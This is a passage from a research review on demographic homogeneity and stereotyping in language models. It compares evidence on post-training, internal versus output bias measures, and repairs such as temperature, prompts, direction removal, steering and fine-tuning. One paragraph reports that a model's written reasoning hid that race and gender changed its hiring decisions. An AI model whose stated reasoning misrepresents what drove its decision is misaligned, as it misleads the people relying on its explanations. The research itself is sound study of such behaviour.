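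The researchers followed three lines of models that start from the same original. The developers trained two of them, Think and Instruct, first to imitate example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. They trained the third, RL-Zero, with only reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the original model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

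| Line | Example answers | Answer pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

All three lines began with the same knowledge from the same text, so post-training alone can remove most of a model's variety. The examples seem to matter more than the method. Think's example answers came from only two other models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Instruct's training on examples started from the Think model after it had lost variety, and typically recovered about 40 percent of the loss.

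*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) similarly finds that training on examples can increase or reduce the variety of a model's output, depending on the model and the data. Even a small part of the data can clearly affect the output. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced a cliché about a man named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

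Karouzos and colleagues did not compare social groups, so none of this yet explains why minorities would fare worse. One possible reason is that people who rate answers tend to prefer typical ones. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that raters favour answers the original model was already likely to give, even among equally correct ones, and that collecting more ratings does not remove this preference.

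Such a preference could make output more uniform and more stereotyped. Suppose the original model gives stories about one group a hardship theme 80 percent of the time and stories about another group 40 percent of the time. If post-training sharpens these probabilities as much as a temperature of 0.5 would, the rates become 94 and 31 percent. The gap in stereotyped content grows from 40 to 63 percentage points, and the first group's stories also become much more alike. This could happen without any loss of detail in the hidden states.

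Post-training could also work by changing the hidden states. Karouzos and colleagues stopped the Think models from reasoning before answering, and the loss of variety remained, which shows that it is built into the model's weights. But the weights produce both the hidden states and the readout, and they did not examine the hidden states. A useful next step would be to generate stories about the same social groups with every Olmo 3 version. If the gap between groups appeared only after post-training, coarse representation in the original model could not be the main cause.

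### Do internal and output measures agree?

If a model's internal representations drive its behaviour, internal measures of bias should predict bias in its output. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this with older systems in which every word has one fixed embedding. They measured internal bias with the Word Embedding Association Test, which shows, for example, how much closer words about careers are to words for men than to words for women. They made the embeddings more biased in some runs and less biased in others, then trained systems on them to detect hate speech or to work out whom a pronoun refers to.

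No correlation held reliably across hundreds of trained systems. In the pronoun task, one type of embedding showed a moderate positive correlation and the other showed none. In hate speech detection, most conditions showed no correlation, and some showed a negative one.

Mismatched tests explain part of this. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with an internal measure built from the words used in the output tests. The correlations became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed weak or absent for hate speech. However, matching the tests can also inflate the correlation. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a strong correlation from earlier work in which both measures used the same dataset. When the researchers took the internal measure from a different dataset, it explained only 2.5 percent of the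 variation in output bias.

*Who is better at math, Jenny or Jingzhen?* (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2024) reports the opposite result, that a model's internal representations and its output show consistent bias. But the paper's internal measure is based on perplexity, which is higher the less probable a sentence is under the model. Perplexity is calculated from the model's next-word probabilities, after the readout, so the study actually compares two measures of output. The agreement also covers only five words for religions (both measures link Japanese names with "Shinto", for example), and the two measures come from different versions of Llama 3.

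Newer research separates what a model associates with a group from how it treats the group's members. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) asked eight models to guess the social status of people with Chilean surnames by dividing 100 points among status levels. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 more high-status points than common ones. Yet when the models scored otherwise identical candidates, the surname made almost no difference in five of the eight models, including Gemini. Across models, the strength of the association correlated at only 0.20 with the surname's effect on scores, although with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The study shows that a model can express an association without acting on it, but it does not test hidden states, because both measures come from the models' answers.

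In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) examined hidden states in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B. They averaged the hidden states for sentences by self-described experts, subtracted the average for novices, and used the result as a direction for expertise. They then asked the models professional questions that ended with a remark such as "For reference, I'm a woman", and measured how far the hidden state lay in that direction.

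The scores varied with race, gender and income, although the paper does not make clear how many of the racial and gender differences were statistically significant. The differences did not always fit familiar stereotypes. Gemma 2 9B, for example, had high expertise scores for low-income, Hispanic and Black users. The reading level of the answers varied much less, and mostly with income, so the models' behaviour showed only part of the differences encoded inside them.

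Steering a model along the expertise direction can change its decisions. When the researchers pushed the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B towards expertise, the share of job applicants it recommended hiring rose from 50 to 75 percent, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 25 percent. Without steering, they found no significant differences in hiring rates between racial or gender groups. An internal difference can therefore affect the output when amplified but be too small, or too easily outweighed by the rest of the prompt, to do so in normal use.

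*The Dialect Tax* (2026) gives an example in which similar-sized changes in hidden states accompany different drops in accuracy. Rewriting questions in African American English changed the hidden states about as much as adding noise or translating the questions did. But accuracy fell by 3.1 percentage points for the dialect, compared with 0.04 to 1.2 points for the other changes.

These studies show that researchers cannot assume an internal bias will appear in a model's output, but none of them measured how finely the model represents each group internally. They measured average associations, similarity or probabilities. Fuentes and Mueller's expertise scores, for instance, could be the same for two groups even if the model distinguished ten kinds of nurse in one group and only one in the other. No published study appears to have tested whether groups with coarser hidden states receive more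 stereotyped descriptions, or whether the coarseness causes the stereotyping.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A causal test has to change internal granularity while leaving the group's average associations alone. The simplest version edits a trained model. If h_i is the hidden state for member i of a group and a is the group's average, the researcher replaces each hidden state with

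$$h_i' = a + \lambda (h_i - a)$$

When λ is 1, nothing changes. When λ is 0.5, each member's representation moves halfway to the group average, and the trace of the group's covariance falls to a quarter of its original value. The average itself stays the same, so the group's average projection onto any direction, such as the one for expertise, does not change. The researcher then asks the model to describe the members and measures how stereotyped the descriptions are, separately from how much they vary.

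This edit takes little compute, but it coarsens a model whose readout is already fixed. The calculation with "resilient" shows that this can make descriptions more stereotyped in a way that coarseness present throughout training would not. Editing a single layer may also have little effect, because later layers can recover details about a person from earlier positions in the text.

A stronger version would train small models from scratch. Researchers could invent a group with several subgroups and write the training text, controlling how often each subgroup has each trait. They would train every model on the same text, but penalize some models for separating the subgroups in their hidden states and reward others for it. Like Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, they would then have many models in which the internal property varies in both directions.

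Several checks would show whether the manipulation worked:

- Probes should identify subgroups less accurately in the penalized models, and the trace of the differences between subgroups should shrink.
- The group's average associations should stay the same.
- The models should write equally well about unrelated subjects, so that general damage cannot explain the result.
- Applying the same penalty to an invented high-status group would show whether coarseness has the same effect whatever the group's status.

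The most informative measure would be how often a model applies the stereotype to people whose details contradict it. These errors could become more common even while average stereotyping across the group stays constant, as in the example with the two subgroups.

If such errors increased as granularity fell, coarse representation would be a cause of stereotyping. If the descriptions became more uniform but not more stereotyped by either measure, the last step of the proposed causal chain would not hold. If neither uniformity nor stereotyping changed, the models would not be using the lost distinctions when they write.

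A positive result would not show how much of the stereotyping in existing models comes from coarseness. To estimate that, researchers would need to measure how much the granularity of a model's representations naturally differs between real groups. They could then use the editing method to reduce the majority group's spread to the minority's level, and see how much of the gap in stereotyping this reproduces. Reducing the majority's spread is a cleaner test than increasing the minority's, because increasing spread with a λ above 1 exaggerates distinctions the model already makes without adding missing ones.

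## Repairs inside the model compared with repairs to its output

When a model screens job applicants, the usual goal is for it to ignore their race and gender, so the repair removes information about groups. A repair for a model that writes about Hmong nurses has to add detail, because the goal is for the model to distinguish one nurse from another. A repair that succeeds at removing group information won't necessarily succeed at adding this detail.

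Some repairs change only the prompt or how the software picks words, and users can apply these to almost any model. Others edit the model's hidden states while it runs or retrain the model, and these usually require access to its weights.

### More random words

The simplest output repair is to make the choice of words more random. Lee (2025), in *Examining the Robustness of Homogeneity Bias to Hyperparameter Adjustments in GPT-4*, tested whether this reduces homogeneity bias. Lee varied the temperature and, separately, a setting called top p. At a top p of 0.8, the software chooses only from the most likely words that together make up 80 percent of the probability, so lower values make the text more predictable. At each setting, GPT-4o mini wrote 50 short stories about each of 60 computer-generated faces of Black and White men and women. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much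 more alike the stories were for Black people than for White people, and for women than for men.

| Setting | Black vs White | Women vs men |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Temperature 1 (default) | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Temperature 2 | −0.06 | 0.26 |
| Top p 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Top p 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Top p 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
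| Top p 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Top p 1 (default) | 0.16 | 0.43 |

The bias was in the usual direction in 19 of the 20 comparisons. The gender gap barely changed with top p, but it grew with temperature up to 1.5. The racial gap was smallest at high temperatures and at low values of top p, although high temperatures increase randomness and low values of top p reduce it.

Neither lowering top p nor raising the temperature is a convincing repair. Lowering top p shrank the racial gap, but it did so by making stories about all four groups more alike. Stories about every group were also more alike at temperature 2 than at 1.5, perhaps because the text was breaking down. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers turned into nonsense at a temperature of 1.4. Even then, the answers were as varied as real people's only in their wording, and were less varied on the three other measures.

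The results are also noisier than Lee's margins of error suggest. Temperature 1 and top p 1 are both defaults, so those two rows should describe the same condition. The gender gap is 0.43 in both, but the racial gap is 0.25 in one and 0.16 in the other, a difference far larger than the reported standard errors of about 0.002. These settings have a limited effect, which fits Lee and Jeon's conclusion that uncertainty about the next word does not explain the bias.

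### Different prompts

Another external repair is to replace a group label with a name. Wang and colleagues tried two names for each combination of Black or White and man or woman, such as Darnell Pierre for a Black man. Names often brought the models' answers as Black men and women closer to what real members of those groups had written, with exceptions such as Llama 2's answers as Black men. Names helped less for White men and women. The test measured whether the answers resembled those of group members, not whether they varied more.

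The same researchers also tested prompts that describe individuals. They asked for 99 answers to each of three questions, including one about the role of technology in therapy. Some prompts gave the model a demographic identity, while others gave it a personality type, an astrological sign or a random persona of at least five sentences, with details like owning a cat named George. Random personas produced the widest range of answers in three of the four models. One of the three measures may exaggerate this, because the answers often repeated details from the persona.

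Of the external repairs, this one comes closest to adding detail, because the prompt supplies distinctions the model might not make by itself. But it does not always work. Jang and colleagues gave each simulated Korean an individual life story, but the simulated Koreans still agreed with one another far more often than real Koreans do.

A third approach is to ask in more than one language. Chelombitko and colleagues asked models for the names of mythological figures in English and in a language linked to the culture. Counting a name as recovered if either language produced it raised the share of names recovered by 8 percentage points over the better single language, a relative gain of 36 percent. A check on 12 of the models indicated that the gain came from switching languages, not from asking more often.

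In practice the gain would be smaller. A person who asks in both languages may get two different names without knowing which is right, so a method for choosing between them could gain at most 8 points. Chelombitko and colleagues also recommend other repairs to the output, such as looking names up in a database, because they argue that models fail at the readout. They did not test these repairs, and the evidence for that diagnosis is weak.

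### Removing a direction

Internal repairs have worked best for making a model treat groups equally. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide whether to interview job applicants whose résumés differed only in signs of race or gender. Each prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. With simple prompts, these instructions kept the racial gap in interview rates to about 2 percentage points or less in four open models.

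The instructions stopped working when the researchers added realistic details. Adding a description of Meta's company culture to the prompt raised the gap in Mistral Small 24B to 11 points. Across all the models tested, including commercial ones, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this. For 63 résumés, changing the applicant's apparent race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

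The researchers then edited the hidden states of the four open models. At each layer, they computed the average hidden state for texts about White people and for texts about Black people. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u of length 1. Let b be the midpoint between the two averages along this direction. The edit replaces each hidden state h with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u - b)\,u$$

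Suppose texts about White people average 3 along the direction and texts about Black people average 1. The edit then sets every hidden state to the midpoint, 2, along that direction, whoever the text is about, and leaves all other directions unchanged. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender, in every layer and at every position in the text.

With the edit, the gaps were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The researchers had found the directions using a separate set of invented scenarios, so the edit also worked on material unlike the texts used to find them. It worked even when the only sign of race was membership of an alumni group, such as that of Morehouse College, a historically Black college. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the edited models scored 0.1 to 3.7 points lower. Setting the value along each direction to zero instead of the midpoint severely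 damaged the Gemma 3 models.

### Why removal does not restore detail

The edit equalizes the groups' averages along one direction, but it cannot widen the spread within a group. If Σ is the covariance matrix of a group's hidden states before the edit and Σ′ the one after it, then

$$\operatorname{tr}\Sigma' = \operatorname{tr}\Sigma - u^{T}\Sigma u$$

The last term is the group's variance along u, which is never negative, so the group's total variance at that layer stays the same or falls. Editing for race and gender together cannot increase it either.

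Suppose a model places three members of group A at (1, −2), (1, 0) and (1, 2), and three members of group B at (−1, −0.2), (−1, 0) and (−1, 0.2). The first number encodes the group, and the second distinguishes its members. The edit sets the first number to 0 for all six people. A hiring decision based on the first number will now treat the groups equally. But the trace is still 4 for group A and 0.04 for group B, so the model still distinguishes the members of group B much less sharply than those of group A.

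In this example, a classifier could still identify two of the three members of group A, because they lie farther out than anyone in group B. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg found a similar problem in 2019. After other researchers had removed a gender direction from word embeddings, words with similar gender stereotypes still clustered together. More thorough methods have the same limit. Karvonen and Marks note that giving groups identical averages can hide group membership perfectly from every linear classifier, but groups with identical averages can still have very different spreads.

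Removing the race direction could still make a model's output less uniform. If the label "African American" leads a model to write about hardship, removal might stop this and make its stories as varied as those about an unspecified person. But the stories might also lose anything specific to African Americans. Karvonen and Marks measured only decisions, so their results do not show whether either would happen.

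Removing information can also backfire. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) simulated conversations in which users asked three open models about foods, hobbies and other everyday topics. The models often inferred the user's identity from stereotypes. After conversations about stereotypically Asian topics, a probe on Gemma 2 9B's hidden states identified the user as Asian 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 7.4 percent after neutral conversations.

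The researchers tried to correct this by steering the models towards a state that represented having no information about the user. For some attributes, the stereotyped group became less likely by one measure. But when the user asked for something that depended on identity, such as films about people from their background, the answers generally mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

The method may be the cause. Neplenbroek and colleagues added a "no information" vector to the hidden states, which does not necessarily cancel the information already there. Karvonen and Marks instead held the value along the group's direction constant.

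### Adding a direction

Steering worked better when Neplenbroek and colleagues used it to add information. Some simulated users stated their identity and then discussed topics associated with another group. Steering the model towards the stated identity made that identity the most likely in more than 77 percent of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. When the steering was too strong, however, the model's answers contained only the group's name.

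*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that five of six open models, given the words "But I ain't doing no dishes", preferred the continuation "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". The researchers used steering to make models continue text in the dialect it was written in. They paired 7,000 tweets in African American English with Standard American English versions and averaged the differences between the two versions' hidden states. They added this average vector at the four layers that seemed to affect the preference most.

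The study compared steering with several rivals:

- prompts, with and without examples
- context-aware decoding, which gives the preceding text more influence on the choice of words
- LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights

Steering had the largest effect on all six models. It raised the rate at which they chose the African American English continuation by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with 6 to 12 for LoRA, the next most effective method. The models still chose the Standard English version 34 to 50 percent of the time.

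Three native speakers from the research team also compared continuations of 200 texts without knowing which came from the steered model. They judged the steered model's version the better match for the dialect in 73 percent of cases and the original model's version in 10 percent. They flagged 5 percent of the steered versions as exaggerated, compared with 35 percent of the original versions. This is good evidence that steering did not produce caricature in individual texts, but the study did not measure whether the steered texts resembled one another.

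Khanuja and colleagues applied steering to national cultures. For each of 22 countries, they took the average activity of the autoencoder features that carried the most information about countries, subtracted the average for the other countries, and added the result to the hidden states. Two language models then judged creative writing by steered models against writing by unsteered models whose prompt included "I am from" and the country's name.

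In the best configuration, which used Gemma 2 9B, the steered text was more faithful to the culture in 48 percent of comparisons and less faithful in 24 percent. It contained rarer cultural content in 53 percent and more common content in 17 percent. For Thailand, the steered text was more faithful in 19 of 25 comparisons and less faithful in 3, but for Egypt it was more faithful in only 5 and less faithful in 11. When the researchers combined steering with the prompt, the text for Egypt was more faithful in 13 comparisons and less faithful in 5.

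These gains are probably smaller than they look. For each country, the researchers chose the lowest steering strength at which the steered text scored higher than the prompted text. If they used the same writing prompts to choose the strength and to count the wins, this choice guaranteed some of the wins. The steering vectors also came partly from statements written by GPT-4.1, which the researchers had asked to include rarer concepts. This may explain some of the gain in rarity. The prompted text was also a weak comparison, because its prompt only added a sentence about the user's origin, without a request to write about that country.

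Even so, steering can only draw on information that a model already contains, so the results for Thailand suggest that Gemma contains more information about the country than it normally uses. This supports the view that output can be uniform because a model fails to use detail it has.

In both the dialect and the culture study, steering adds the same vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to every hidden state at a given layer:

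$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

This shifts all of a group's points together, so the distances between them and the trace of the covariance matrix stay the same. The vector brings the group's average closer to a target, such as typical Thai writing, but adds no new distinctions among Thai people. Rarity does not measure such distinctions either. If every story about Thailand mentioned the same obscure festival, each would score well for rarity, but the stories would still be alike. Khanuja and colleagues warn that strong steering could produce caricatures.

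Steering can still change how varied the output is, because the readout is not linear. In the earlier example, the two subgroups have scores of −1 and 3 for "resilient", which give probabilities of 27 and 95 percent, a difference of 68 percentage points. Lowering both scores by 1 gives probabilities of 12 and 88 percent and widens the difference to 76 points. Raising both by 1 gives 50 and 98 percent and narrows it to 48 points. The same kind of edit can therefore make descriptions of a group more or less varied, depending on the group's starting scores.

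### Retraining the model

Retraining is the most direct way to add detail, because it can give a model information that its original training text lacked. But adding more text may not help the groups that need it. In Zhou and colleagues' study of country names, RoBERTa, which was trained on far more text than BERT, filled in the hidden name correctly 39 percent of the time for the quarter of countries with the largest economies and 14 percent for the quarter with the smallest. BERT scored 42 and 26 percent, a narrower gap.

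Zhou and colleagues trained BERT further on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences about each of 20 randomly chosen countries. Its accuracy rose from 31.8 to 44.6 percent for those countries but fell from 31.6 to 28.9 percent for the others.

Some of the gain may come from BERT predicting the 20 countries more often. Correct answers for these countries rose by 40 percent, but their share of all BERT's country predictions rose from 18 to 44 percent. Unless BERT predicted far fewer countries overall, its predictions of these 20 were right less often than before. The researchers did not remeasure how distinct the countries' embeddings were, so the experiment does not show that the extra training made the representations more detailed.

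Fine-tuning on cultural data can remove variety. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned six open models on answers to the World Values Survey, using 20 real respondents from each of 14 countries. They then asked the models to answer as 80 other respondents from each country. The models' alignment score, which measured how close each answer was to the real person's, rose by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100.

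A diversity score measured how much the answers differed between personas from different countries. A score of 0 means everyone gave the same answer. Real people scored 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before fine-tuning, and between 0.5 and 10.6 afterwards. Leaving American and Australian respondents out of the training data made little difference, so those two countries' answers do not explain the drop.

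One question was about how much people trust those of another nationality. About 54 percent of respondents trusted them somewhat, 27 percent not very much and 15 percent not at all. Nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "not very much" every time.

The alignment score partly rewards such uniformity. On this four-option question, an answer scores 100 points if it matches the real person's and loses 33 points for each step away from it. If the remaining 4 percent of people chose complete trust, the strategies would score as follows.

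| Strategy | Average alignment score |
|---|---|
| Always "somewhat" | 80 |
| Always "not very much" | 74 |
| Random answers in the same proportions as real people | 73 |

A model that reproduced the real variety but could not predict individuals would therefore score lower than one that gave everyone the same answer, so developers who looked only at alignment could miss the problem. The score does not explain why the models' answers became uniform, because the models were not trained on it.

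Zhang and colleagues also examined which of the models' internal units, or neurons, were most active during the survey. In most cases, fine-tuning replaced more than 90 percent of these neurons, usually with a smaller set. The researchers interpret this as a narrowing of the models' cultural representations. But neurons in the last layers help produce the answer, so a model could have fewer active neurons simply because it gives everyone nearly the same answer.

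Alignment for one Nigerian persona fell in every model family, most sharply in a Qwen model, from 52 to 38. But this is only one persona, and the diversity score covers all countries together, so the study does not establish that minorities lost more than majorities.

### How the repairs compare

| Repair | Outcome measured | Rival tested | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature, Lee | Homogeneity bias | Lower temperatures | Racial gap disappears at 2, gender gap remains | Stories more alike at 2 than at 1.5 |
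| Higher temperature, Wang and colleagues | Variety compared with real people | Default temperature | Still below real people on three of four measures | Nonsense at 1.4 |
| Names, Wang and colleagues | Similarity to members' own answers | Group labels | Often closer for Black men and women | Less benefit for White men and women |
| Two languages, Chelombitko and colleagues | Correct names | Better single language | 8 points more | Someone must choose between answers |
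| Removing directions, Karvonen and Marks | Gap in interview rates | Anti-bias prompts | From up to 11 points to below 2.5 | 0.1 to 3.7 points on MMLU |
| Dialect steering, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* | Choice of matching dialect | Prompts, decoding, LoRA | 18 to 24 points more, against 6 to 12 for LoRA | Standard English up to 19 percent less predictable to the model |
| Cultural steering, Khanuja and colleagues | Faithfulness, as judged by models | One-sentence prompt | 48 percent wins, 24 percent losses | Worse than the prompt for Egypt and Israel |
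| Training on 20 countries, Zhou and colleagues | Correct country names | Original model | 13 points more | 3 points less for other countries |
| Cultural fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues | Alignment with real answers | Original models | 1.7 to 11.9 points more | Diversity falls to between 0.5 and 10.6 |

In all three studies that directly compared an internal edit with prompts, the edit worked better. However, each measured how a model treats or portrays a group on average. Lee measured variety, as did Wang and colleagues, but both tested only external repairs, such as changes to prompts and sampling settings. No trial in the table compared an internal repair with an external one using homogeneity bias as the outcome.

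Researchers could run such a trial with an open model. They could have it write stories about the eight groups in Lee and colleagues' original study, once without any repair and once with each of several repairs, such as a higher temperature, individual details in the prompt, removal of the race and gender directions, and steering. They would need to measure the variety of the stories about each group as well as the gap between groups, since a repair can close the gap by making the stories about every group uniform. They would also need to measure stereotyped content separately and compare the stories with texts by real members of the groups.

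The trial should include steering that adds a different vector to each story, for example an occupation vector to one and a temperament vector to another. This could make the stories more varied, whereas adding the same vector to every story shifts them all in the same direction. A prompt can also add variety by describing a different person each time. Comparing the two methods with identical details would show whether adding the details inside the model works any better than writing them in the prompt.
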